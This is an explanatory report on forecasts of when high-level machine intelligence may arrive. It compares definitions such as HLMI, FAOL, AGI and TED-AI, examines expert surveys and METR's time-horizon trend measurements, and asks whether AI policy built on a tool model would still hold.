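# How soon high-level machine intelligence may arrive, and whether policy made for AI tools would cope

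## The question, and what high-level machine intelligence means

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is possible future artificial intelligence that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without human help. No such machines exist in December 2026, and researchers' estimates of when they might exist differ by decades. Meanwhile, governments are writing laws and standards for today's AI, and some of those rules may still be in force when HLMI arrives. Whether that matters depends on how soon HLMI arrives and how much current policy depends on AI staying roughly as it is.

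The case for acting early has four premises and a conclusion:

1. HLMI may arrive within the working life of policy that governments are making now.
2. Much of that policy takes for granted that AI is a tool.
3. That assumption fails for general and autonomous systems.
4. Repair after such systems arrive may come too late.

*Conclusion:* governments should make policy now that would still work under HLMI.

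The claim about dates requires only a real chance that HLMI arrives while a law from the 2020s is still in use, so someone whose best guess is 2060 can accept it. Anyone can check the laws themselves to test the claim that policy treats AI as a tool, for instance by supposing that each system has a fixed purpose and that its output takes effect only through a person. Whether that assumption fails depends on how AI systems behave. It could fail well before HLMI, since a system can be general and autonomous enough to make a rule hard to apply without outperforming every worker. The worry that the laws would be fixed too late depends on how fast AI advances compared with how fast legislatures act.

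Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion also depends on judging that preparing too soon would do less harm than preparing too late. Policy designed for HLMI has drawbacks if HLMI comes late or takes an unforeseen form. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science for governments, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this the "evidence dilemma": early action can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave a society exposed.

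### Basic terms

An AI model is a computer program that gets its abilities from training on large amounts of data, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Many current models are general-purpose, meaning the same model can write a letter, translate it and find an error in a spreadsheet.

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, acting through other software with little human supervision. For example, an agent asked about a trip to Lisbon books the flights, whereas a chatbot only writes an itinerary.

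A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, which lets researchers compare one model with another. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), a study at the research group Epoch AI, gives several reasons why high scores can mislead. Designers often calibrate benchmarks to separate new models from old ones, without measuring either against people. They also favour tasks that are easy to grade. And developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on a benchmark.

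A median forecast is the year by which a forecaster or group gives an event a 50% chance of having happened. There can still be a large chance that the event happens much earlier or much later. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The respondents' combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. For a government deciding how urgently to act, the 10% year may matter as much as the median.

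### What AI can do in December 2026

The strongest models now do advanced mathematics and operate ordinary office software. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open since 1859, found with the company's model Claude. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model it launched in September, describes an agent that fills in online forms, updates customer records, researches a question on the web, analyses scientific data, and installs and tests software. That model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer use, taking roughly 40 minutes a task. The newsletter Latent Space reported at the launch that the model had also scored 97.6% on the hardest versions of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Yet *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*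 (Hong, 2026) reported that when Epoch AI gave six leading models tasks from its own working week, none met the standard it sets for employees.

### The survey definition of HLMI

AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) four times since 2016. According to Grace and colleagues, it defines HLMI as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The two provisos that follow change what a predicted arrival date means.

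Under one proviso, respondents should ignore aspects of a task for which being human is itself an advantage. The survey's only example is jury service. A machine might weigh evidence better than any juror, but a defendant has a right to be judged by people, so HLMI does not require machines to serve as jurors. It is not obvious how far the proviso reaches. Some patients want a human nurse, and some congregations would not accept a sermon from a machine. A forecaster who excludes all such work is predicting an easier milestone than one who excludes only jury service.

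The other proviso, "Think feasibility, not adoption," means that HLMI arrives once machines could do the work, whatever employers, customers or regulators decide. In the survey's questions about single tasks, "feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could build the capability in less than a year if it chose to. HLMI could therefore arrive while most people still have jobs.

Respondents must also assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption, so a researcher who expects a major war in the 2030s has to leave it out of the forecast.

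The condition about cost is hard to define because automation would itself change prices. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D*, by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, defines a related milestone and at first required AI to be twice as cheap as human experts. Greenblatt dropped this requirement because, once AI outperforms the experts, their wages should fall and the price of computing should rise until many employers hardly care which they hire. At market prices, AI would then have no large cost advantage even though it had overtaken people. One solution is to compare costs at the prices that would have held without the automation. The HLMI question does not specify which prices respondents should use.

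### Neighbouring terms

Full automation of labour (FAOL) comes from the same surveys. An occupation counts as fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than people, with both of the HLMI provisos in place. FAOL arrives when every occupation is fully automatable. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes it as the point when, for any occupation, "machines could be built" to do the work. Respondents have never answered as though HLMI would bring FAOL with it, or very close, although this would seem to follow if an occupation is more or less a set of tasks.

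Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the most familiar term in the field and the least settled. OpenAI's definition, which Ajeya Cotra quotes in the newsletter *Planned Obsolescence*, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI*, by researchers from the Center for AI Safety and many universities, instead measures AI against human cognitive abilities, with no reference to jobs or prices. A more exact version comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a regular panel of AI experts and of forecasters with strong records. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI is a commercially available system that passes two tests:

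- In every occupation that is mainly non-physical, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks that the job involves.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The human standard is performance in 2025, so the target doesn't rise as professionals get better with AI help. The HLMI question sets no such year, so respondents have to decide whether its "human workers" are using AI.

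The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model from a group that has largely given up the word AGI as too vague, defines Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In its thought experiment, the system is placed in the present day with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. It qualifies if it could then fully automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the United States. It need not do them all at once, but it must manage any tenth of them using half of the country's AI computing power. Greenblatt's version requires the AI to beat top experts at virtually everything one can do remotely, at least twice as fast and at no more than five times the cost.

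A weakness in this definition came up in the discussion under Greenblatt's essay. Some engineers in the supply chain for AI chips know things about their own plant that no outsider could know. An AI might need a month of their help before it could replace them, and on a strict reading that would delay TED-AI until long after machines had surpassed experts at everything that mattered. Greenblatt conceded that the written definition doesn't settle this, and now excludes narrow experience specific to one job.

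The term "transformative AI" is defined by the AI's effects on society. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI Hype* found meanings ranging from the reorganisation of a few industries to a transition as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters usually mean a change at the upper end of that range, and their definition doesn't specify what the AI can do, how it does it or what it costs.

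Superintelligence means AI far beyond human ability, but writers measure "far" differently. The AI Futures Project requires a superintelligence to be ahead of the best humans by twice as much as the best humans are ahead of the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. AI Impacts asked about machines "vastly better than humans at all professions", and counted vastly cheaper work as vastly better. Its definition includes manual work such as plumbing and surgery, and a machine no more skilled than people could qualify if it cost almost nothing.

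| Milestone | Physical work | Cost | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, AI Impacts | Included | Below human cost | Not required |
| FAOL, AI Impacts | Included | Below human cost | Not required; it is enough that someone could build the machines |
| AGI, Forecasting Research Institute | Excluded | Up to five times human cost | Must be on sale; nobody need buy it |
| TED-AI, AI Futures Project | Excluded | No price test, but a limit on computing power | Not required |
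| TED-AI, Greenblatt | Excluded | Up to five times human cost, at twice the speed | Not required |
| Transformative AI, usual sense in forecasting | Not specified | Not specified | Required in practice, since only effects count |
| Superintelligence, AI Futures Project | Excluded | No price test | Not required |
| Superintelligence, AI Impacts | Included | "Vastly cheaper" is one way to qualify | Not required |

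### Three hard cases

In late 2026, AI is roughly at the point where it can prove famous theorems but falls short at routine office research. Hong and colleagues found that the two leading models of October earned 65% of the marks on Epoch's real tasks. In June, The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* described a harsher test, with projects spread over several weeks and thousands of emails, transcripts and data files. The best model of the time met every criterion on just 3% of the tasks. Stronger models tended to meet the obvious requirements but miss details that could be found only by combining several sources. Theorems have precise statements and proofs that a computer can check, which office work usually lacks.

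Such a system is not HLMI, because HLMI must be better than people at every task, and even one kind of exception rules it out. It also fails the Forecasting Research Institute's test for AGI and does not qualify as TED-AI. HLMI must also work unaided, and by Alpöge's own account a human guided much of the approach to the Riemann proof. But the system might still be transformative. If it sped up science enough, it could change the economy beyond recognition even if it still handled quarterly reports badly.

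A system that can do all desk work but no plumbing splits the definitions more evenly. If it is on sale at a tolerable price, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel should call it AGI, and if it matches the top experts, it is also TED-AI. It is neither HLMI nor FAOL until a machine can do the plumbing too. How long that will take is disputed. Cotra, in a Planned Obsolescence essay on automation milestones, expects AI to take over AI research first, then learn the physical skills of mining, electrical work and chip manufacture with far less data than today's systems need. On that view, plumbing would follow desk work fairly soon. Someone who thinks progress in robotics depends mainly on factories, materials and years of trials in real houses would expect a long gap.

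Intuition about which jobs are hard is little help in predicting when AI will be able to do them. Researchers in the 2023 survey thought AI would need about 17 years to be able to wire a new house, and about 27 to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. AI solved one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, within three years of the survey.

The last case is a machine that can do a job no firm lets it do. Suppose a machine reads medical scans more accurately and cheaply than any radiologist, but the law still requires a doctor to read them. Under the definition of HLMI, the radiologist's task counts as one a machine can do. The juror's case is different because being human is part of what the court wants from a juror, whereas the hospital wants a correct reading and the obstacle is a rule. If the law also banned the machine from sale, it would no longer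 count under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, even though its abilities had not changed. The definition of transformative AI is even more sensitive to such rules, because a machine has to be used to transform anything.

Some forecasters want the definition to require adoption as well as capability. Cotra proposes replacing AGI with a "self-sufficient AI population", meaning AI systems, together with their chips, power plants and robots, that could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human died. This would require AI to be already at work throughout the supply chain. Cotra sees that as an advantage, expecting AI companies and their suppliers to automate themselves within a couple of years of being able to. That seems plausible for an industry that is already trying, but hospitals and courts move more slowly, and their pace depends partly on what legislators allow.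 A forecast of adoption is therefore partly a forecast of policy, which makes it hard for policymakers to use as a guide.

### How people who agree can differ by decades

Two advisers to a minister could hold identical beliefs about how AI will develop and still give different dates for when it will be able to do everybody's job, because they interpret the question differently. Both might expect that AI on sale by 2032 will do nearly all desk work, that robots will be able to handle any manual trade by 2048, and that employers will finish switching over around 2075. If the minister asked for a date, an adviser who had the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI in mind would say 2032, and one who had in mind a world in which machines actually do the jobs would say 2075.

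Something like this happens in AI Impacts' own data. In the latest round, which researchers answered in late 2024, the median date was 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for FAOL, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). In the 2023 round the gap was about 70 years. Different researchers answered the two questions, but the survey divided them at random, so the gap should come from how the questions were asked rather than from different views about AI. Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause. They suggest that people asked about occupations may think more of physical work, or may forecast adoption despite the instruction not to. The FAOL question also comes after several questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and thinking through examples may lead people to give later dates. It also lacks the instruction to assume that science continues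 undisturbed.

Claims that AGI has already arrived also depend on how it is defined. OpenAI's Greg Brockman said at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that AGI is here, Latent Space reported. Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026, and 22.3% agreed that AGI exists, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). The question was about a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. This definition set no price and did not require success in every occupation. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts, working in the spring with the stricter definition, gave a median of 2050. They were also answering an odder question, which was when more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists, supposing that this happens before 2100. Newer models and a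 different sample of people explain some of the gap between "already" and 2050, and the different definitions must explain a good part of the rest.

Small differences in wording can change a forecast as much as a different definition can. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that "virtually all cognitive tasks" is like "almost" the speed of light, where going from 98% to 99% is far harder than going from 97% to 98%. The comparison also fits HLMI, which requires machines to do every task. If the last few tasks are much harder to automate than the rest, even someone who is certain how fast AI will improve could forecast dates decades apart for "95%" of tasks and "every" task.

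Forecasters who share a mathematical model can also disagree about what a milestone requires. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project both estimate the date of an Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. One input is the length of task, measured in a skilled person's working time, that an AI must complete with 80% reliability before it qualifies. In April 2026 Kokotajlo put this length at one year and Lifland put it at 125 years. Changing that input alone moved the model's date from October 2028 to December 2029. The effect is modest only because progress in the model is so rapid at that stage. With slower progress, the same disagreement over what the job requires would shift the date by many more years.

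Cotra says that, for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. She distinguishes three stages in any sector. At adequacy, machines could just about keep the work going with no humans. At parity, losing the machines would hurt the work more than losing the humans. At supremacy, output would rise if the humans left. Cotra guesses that AI research will reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year. A headline that "AI will automate research" could refer to any of these stages, and at parity people would probably still be better at many important parts of the work.

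This matters when reading charts that compare famous forecasters. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) plots fifteen forecasters and forecasting groups on one scale, according to when most purely cognitive labour will be automatable at better quality, speed and cost than humans can offer. FutureSearch admits that this definition is a bit of a stretch for some of them. The chart is still useful for seeing whether each person's date has moved earlier or later over time, but a gap between two people's dates may reflect different opinions or only different definitions.

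The right milestone for a government depends on the decision it faces. Planning for pensions or unemployment insurance needs a date for adoption, because payrolls change only when employers adopt the technology. Rules about who may build or run very capable systems need a date for capability. Waiting for full HLMI would be too late for those rules, because a system that matched the best experts at all desk work could design weapons or run a company's research before machines could do physical jobs such as plumbing. A late date for HLMI weakens the first premise of the argument for early action, but it is less reassuring than it seems, because the general and autonomous systems that the third premise describes could arrive many years sooner.

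## What surveys of researchers and forecasters say about the date

The longest record of expert opinion on HLMI comes from AI Impacts, which has put almost identical questions to published AI researchers since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the fourth round, which was conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Portfolio reported that the researchers' combined forecast gives HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2042, which was 18 years away when they answered. In the 2016 survey, the date for a 50% chance was 45 years away.

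| Round | Respondents | 50% year for HLMI | 50% year for FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The 2059 figure comes from *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022), an early report on the 2022 survey round. The later journal paper gives 2060.

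Most of the change in the expected date for high-level machine intelligence came between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. Forecasts for particular tasks changed far less. Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 32 tasks, such as folding laundry, and found that the expected dates had moved only one year earlier on average. Eleven had moved later. It is odd that the date for high-level machine intelligence moved twelve or thirteen years earlier while the dates for steps towards it barely changed. Perhaps researchers had come to expect faster progress once those tasks were done, but their forecasts of the more distant date may also depend a good deal on the mood in the field.

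*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports similar dates from a poll in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. The poll used a looser definition of HLMI, requiring only that machines could carry out most human professions as well as a typical person.

### From individual answers to one date

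No respondent is ever asked for the headline date in the form in which newspapers print it. AI Impacts calculates it in four steps:

1. It splits respondents at random. Half say in how many years the chance of HLMI will reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half give the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years.
2. It fits a smooth curve to each person's three answers, which supplies a probability for every future year. The curve is a gamma distribution, a standard statistical shape with a long tail towards late dates.
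3. For each year, it averages the probabilities of all the respondents.
4. It reads off the year in which the average reaches 50%.

Two invented respondents illustrate the two ways of asking the question. Ana, asked for years, says the chance of HLMI will reach 10% in 4 years, 50% in 10 and 90% in 20. Ben, asked for probabilities, says 5% within 10 years, 15% within 20 and 40% within 40. Ben didn't name a year for a 50% chance, but the curve fitted to his answers reaches 50% after about 49 years.

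| Years from now | Ana | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 5% | 27% |
| 18 | 86% | 13% | 49% |
| 20 | 90% | 15% | 53% |
| 40 | Nearly 100% | 40% | 70% |

The average passes 50% after a little over 18 years. That is much closer to Ana's 10 years than to Ben's 49, because Ana soon becomes almost certain while Ben spreads his expectations over a century. The late end of the forecast depends almost entirely on Ben, so the average does not reach 90% for about 87 years.

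One alternative is to take the median probability for each year instead of the mean. If a third respondent agreed exactly with Ben, the mean would reach 50% after about 29 years and the median after 49. Adamczewski (2024) used the median to reanalyse the 2023 data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, but had very low confidence that this was an improvement. Averaging the years themselves does not give a useful result, because a few respondents gave such large numbers that the mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years.

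The gamma curve is also flawed because it has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually cannot pass through all three of a person's answers. Adamczewski found very poor fits for more than 15% of the responses he examined. One respondent put the chance of a milestone within 150 years at 90%, but on the fitted curve it was 99.98%. The errors largely cancel out in the combined forecast, which hardly changed when Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with ones that matched every answer exactly.

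The form of the question matters much more. In the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues found that HLMI reached a 50% chance of arriving in 17 years when people were asked to name years, but in 34 years when they were asked to give probabilities. AI Impacts had assigned people to the two questions at random, so both groups should have held similar views. Nobody knows which wording better reflects what researchers believe, or whether most of them have a settled belief. Adamczewski concedes that a purist might call expert opinion on the subject "undefined or unstable".

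The answers look like rough guesses. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first round, reports median answers for FAOL of 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 for an even chance and 200 for a 90% chance. A government would be unwise to treat an estimate of 2042 as different from one of 2045. The survey is better evidence that many researchers consider HLMI possible within a few decades and have moved their estimates earlier.

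### Fifty-six years between tasks and jobs

The gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts has narrowed since 2022 but is still large. Grace and colleagues suggest that one reason may be that some respondents forecast adoption by mistake. This is plausible, because *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes FAOL as requiring "economic deployment", which the survey tells respondents to disregard. If specialists can read the question that way, a researcher spending 15 minutes on the survey could too.

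Respondents also disagree more sharply about jobs (FAOL) than about tasks (HLMI). Adamczewski found that the 2023 forecasts for FAOL by 2080 or 2100 clustered near 0% and near 100%, while forecasts for HLMI never split so cleanly. Averaging these two groups by AI Impacts' method gives the strange result that the chance of FAOL does not reach 80% until 2843.

Grace and colleagues also asked researchers what fraction of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it. Projecting that rate forward gave a median of 19 years from 2023, which is closer to the 24 years forecast for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. This is weak support for the earlier date, because the projection assumes steady progress and treats each area separately. An AI that matched people in every area of research might still be unable to do every job.

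Adamczewski proposes treating high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) as two wordings of one question and giving the answers to each equal weight. Applied to the 2023 data, this method gives a 20% chance that all human work will be automatable by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Adamczewski also uses medians, so combining the questions explains only part of the difference between the 2073 date and AI Impacts' 2047.

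The proposal is partly meant to stop readers from choosing whichever date they like. Of seven academic articles that Adamczewski found citing either forecast, six gave only the date for HLMI and one gave both. Grace had already acknowledged the problem in 2022, introducing that year's HLMI figure with the caveat that it was biased because it left out the answers about FAOL.

A combined date may not correspond to any single event. If half the people answering about jobs have adoption in mind, then 2073 lies somewhere between the year when machines could do the work and the year when they will be doing it. Adamczewski replies that AI Impacts already combines answers to two wordings that produce dates differing by a factor of two, and that nobody objects. But those wordings plainly concern the same event, and it is less clear that HLMI and FAOL do. Adamczewski expresses only moderate confidence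 in combining the HLMI and FAOL answers.

Adamczewski thinks any summary should show how much respondents disagree. A quarter of them gave less than a 1% chance of full automation by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%. The 95% band on AI Impacts' own charts is much narrower than that range because it shows only how precisely the survey measured the average. Readers could easily mistake it for a sign that experts broadly agree.

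The choice of method matters less to the first premise of the argument for early action than one might expect. Even the combined forecast, which is much later than the date usually quoted, gives a one-in-five chance that machines could do all human work by 2048, when a law passed in 2026 would be 22 years old.

### Who answers the surveys

For the 2024 round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at any of six leading conferences and journals. Portfolio reports that 2,052 people replied, about 10%, and that AI Impacts analysed 1,580 replies after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. The response rate in 2023 was 15%.

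A low response rate biases a survey only if the people who reply think differently from those who do not. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the 2023 survey, the organisation paid respondents, sent many reminders and described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong views on AI risk would have no special reason to take part. About 95% of those who answered one question finished the survey. AI Impacts also looked up details of people who had not replied. Researchers with a first degree from Asia were only 84% as likely to answer as the average, and those who did answer expected HLMI earlier than others. Correcting for this would make the forecast date slightly earlier.

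AI safety researchers are probably more willing than others to take part, but they cannot have had much influence on the results, as only about 10% of respondents reported a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. The choice of whom to invite may be a larger problem. The leading AI companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its names, so the survey probably includes too few of the people who build the strongest models. These developers know more about unreleased systems than academics do. They also chose to work at companies whose stated aim is to build AGI, which may reflect expectations they held before they saw any of those systems.

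The answers are also two years old. Researchers gave them almost two years before Alpöge found a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. The 50% date moved five years earlier between 2023 and 2024, and it is unlikely to have stayed at 2042 since then, but we can only guess how far it has moved until AI Impacts repeats the survey.

### A panel that answers every month

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel about AGI, which the institute defines by non-physical work alone. The panel includes AI scientists, economists and policy researchers, as well as superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions. The institute asked them how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists, and in what year this would happen if it did.

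The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100. If it comes, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

A reader who sees "2050" may take it for the year when AGI becomes as likely as not, but that leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. Multiplying the two parts gives a rough correction:

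- **By 2039:** 80% × 25% = 20%
- **By 2050:** 80% × 50% = 40%
- **By 2065:** 80% × 75% = 60%

On these figures, the chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s, about halfway between 2050 and 2065. For superforecasters, the chance by 2047 is about 40%.

The calculations are approximate because the median expert on one part of the question may not be the median expert on the other. In a panel of three, for example, one member might give AGI a 60% chance this century and, if it comes, a 50% chance of arriving by 2050. Another might say 80% and 20%, and the third 100% and 90%. The medians, 80% and 50%, multiply to 40%, but the members' own chances of AGI by 2050 are 30%, 16% and 90%, so the true median is 30%. The calculation would be exact if the same person were in the middle on both parts. That may be roughly the case, since people who are sure that AGI will come probably tend to expect it soon,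 but checking this would require the individual answers.

The question is also about a vote, and AGI could exist for some time before most of the panel accepted it. A panellist might even doubt that colleagues will ever agree on whether a system meets a demanding definition. Forecasts of other people's opinions are easy to misreport, and the institute did so with a different question. Commenters on *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel, pointed out that the report had presented such a forecast as a plain probability. In the corrected version, the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say in 2030 that AI most resembles a scenario of rapid progress. An expert could give that answer while being certain that most of the panel will choose a different scenario.

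On average, experts on the same panel gave a 24% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be comparable to that of agriculture, and an 11% chance that it would be comparable to the rise of humans. Together that is 35%, well above the rough 20% for AGI by 2039, though the figures are not strictly comparable because the first is a mean and the second a product of medians. Still, the experts apparently consider it quite possible that AI will transform society before it meets the institute's definition of AGI, which makes the late median for AGI less reassuring for policy.

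Experts' average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 rose only slightly between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-level scale where 8 stands for the most important technology of a century. Superforecasters' average rating started lower and changed about twice as much.

### Groups closer to the technology

People who follow AI closely or work on its dangers usually give much earlier dates. But they chose their field or hobby partly because of what they already believed, so a survey of them cannot show that knowing more about AI leads people to expect high-level machine intelligence sooner.

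Prediction platforms are open to almost anyone. On prediction markets people bet money on an outcome, while on Metaculus, the best-known forecasting site for questions of this kind, they compete for accuracy scores. In early 2026, prediction markets' central estimates for AGI fell in the 2030s, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. These forecasts respond to news within hours, which is a great advantage over a survey that takes 21 months to publish. But rewards for accuracy work poorly over long periods. Someone who bets on AGI in 2045 must tie up money for two decades, and someone who expects AI to end the world has no reason to bet on it. People who choose to forecast AGI are also likely to be enthusiasts.

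Self-selection has a clearer effect in the AI 2025 survey, whose respondents volunteered to forecast the year's progress in AI. They put HLMI in 2028, which is 14 years earlier than the date in AI Impacts' 2024 round, though both surveys asked about HLMI.

Playtech's account of the October 2026 Cybernews poll gives similarly early dates for AGI, from 103 people who had written AI papers. Besides the 22.3% who thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five, so about two thirds thought it would exist by 2031 at the latest. Yet 52.4% also thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough. Either many respondents expect one very soon, or they didn't compare their answers to the two questions. The poll's definition of AGI was easier to meet than the Forecasting Research Institute's, and with so few respondents, each percentage could easily be off by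 about eight points.

In February 2026, a still more select group of 59 AI safety leaders, invited to a summit on threats to humanity's survival, gave a median of 2033 for a 50% chance of AGI. By the autumn, some of the field's best-known figures had become more alarmed. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project as now expecting an "intelligence explosion", a rapid feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own improvement, in 2027. The magazine attributes much of the shift to a November report by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, on how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic.

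These people form a small community, read the same reports and influence one another, so their views should not be counted as separate pieces of evidence. Anthropic also withheld the most important data behind METR's findings, so most of them had to judge METR's report without it. Even so, Mother Jones found that most of the community considered the gravest dangers more likely to be a few years away than a few months. The people quoted in headlines were more worried than most.

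The heads of AI companies see evidence that outsiders don't, and they have strong reasons to sound confident. Predicting an early date can attract investors and staff, and it may persuade a government that their company deserves special attention. In October 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that AI more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields could come as early as 2026. A month earlier, Sam Altman of OpenAI had written that superintelligence was possible within "a few thousand days", which would mean around the early 2030s. Portfolio notes that the median member of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel expects far less progress than the heads of the leading laboratories do.

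Amodei's and Altman's dates differ from the survey medians partly because both men were writing about what could happen, and neither gave a year for a 50% chance. Their dates are more comparable to a survey's 10% forecasts than to its medians. Respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave HLMI, a harder target than Amodei's, a 10% chance of arriving by 2027, two decades before their median date. Ordinary researchers therefore also considered very early arrival a serious possibility.

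## Forecasts built from measured trends

Some forecasters measure how fast AI is improving and extend the trend to estimate when HLMI will arrive. Anyone can check their arithmetic, which is not true of an opinion given in a survey. But nobody can measure progress towards HLMI directly. The most influential trend covers software tasks, so forecasters who use it also need reasons to think that success in software will carry over to other work.

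### How METR measures a time horizon

An AI's time horizon is the length of task that it completes at a stated success rate, where length means the time a skilled person needs. METR estimates it in four steps:

1. Contractors with about five years' experience in software, machine learning or cybersecurity do each task against the clock. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, a kind of average that one very slow attempt does not distort much.
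2. Each AI attempts every task several times without help, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.
3. METR fits a curve relating the AI's chance of success to the length of the task.
4. It reads off the lengths at which the curve passes through 50% and 80%.

The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not on how long an AI can work alone. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A 50% horizon describes the AI's average success rate on tasks of that length, and its chance of success on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

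The curve is logistic, which means that success is almost certain on very short tasks and falls towards zero on very long ones. The formula in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) simplifies to:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.6 roughly reproduce METR's results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. With those values, the AI has an 82% chance of completing a one-hour task, a 50% chance for a 12-hour task and a 30% chance for a 48-hour task. Its 80% horizon is 12 × (1/4)^(1/0.6) hours, or about 71 minutes, which is a tenth of its 50% horizon.

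### The latest figures and their limits

METR's Time Horizon 1.1, a set of 228 tasks, gives these results:

| AI model | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The figure for Opus 4.6 includes a correction from March 2026 that lowered recent results by up to 20%. The others predate it.

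The estimated doubling time of the horizon depends on the start date. METR found a doubling time of 196 days for the period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The estimate also depends on the choice of tasks. METR's previous task set gave 109 days, rather than 89, for the period since 2024.

In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and none takes over 30 hours. When an AI passes most of them, its estimated horizon depends on a handful of tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated how long the others take. It thinks about 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length, and that most of the longest tasks probably take less time than listed.

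METR's estimate of the time horizon for Opus 4.6 depends heavily on which tasks are included and how they are scored. Leaving out the tasks that METR has made public lowers the horizon from 12 hours to about seven. If METR counted every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success, the horizon would fall to nine hours despite the AI's better record, because the fitted curve would become steeper.

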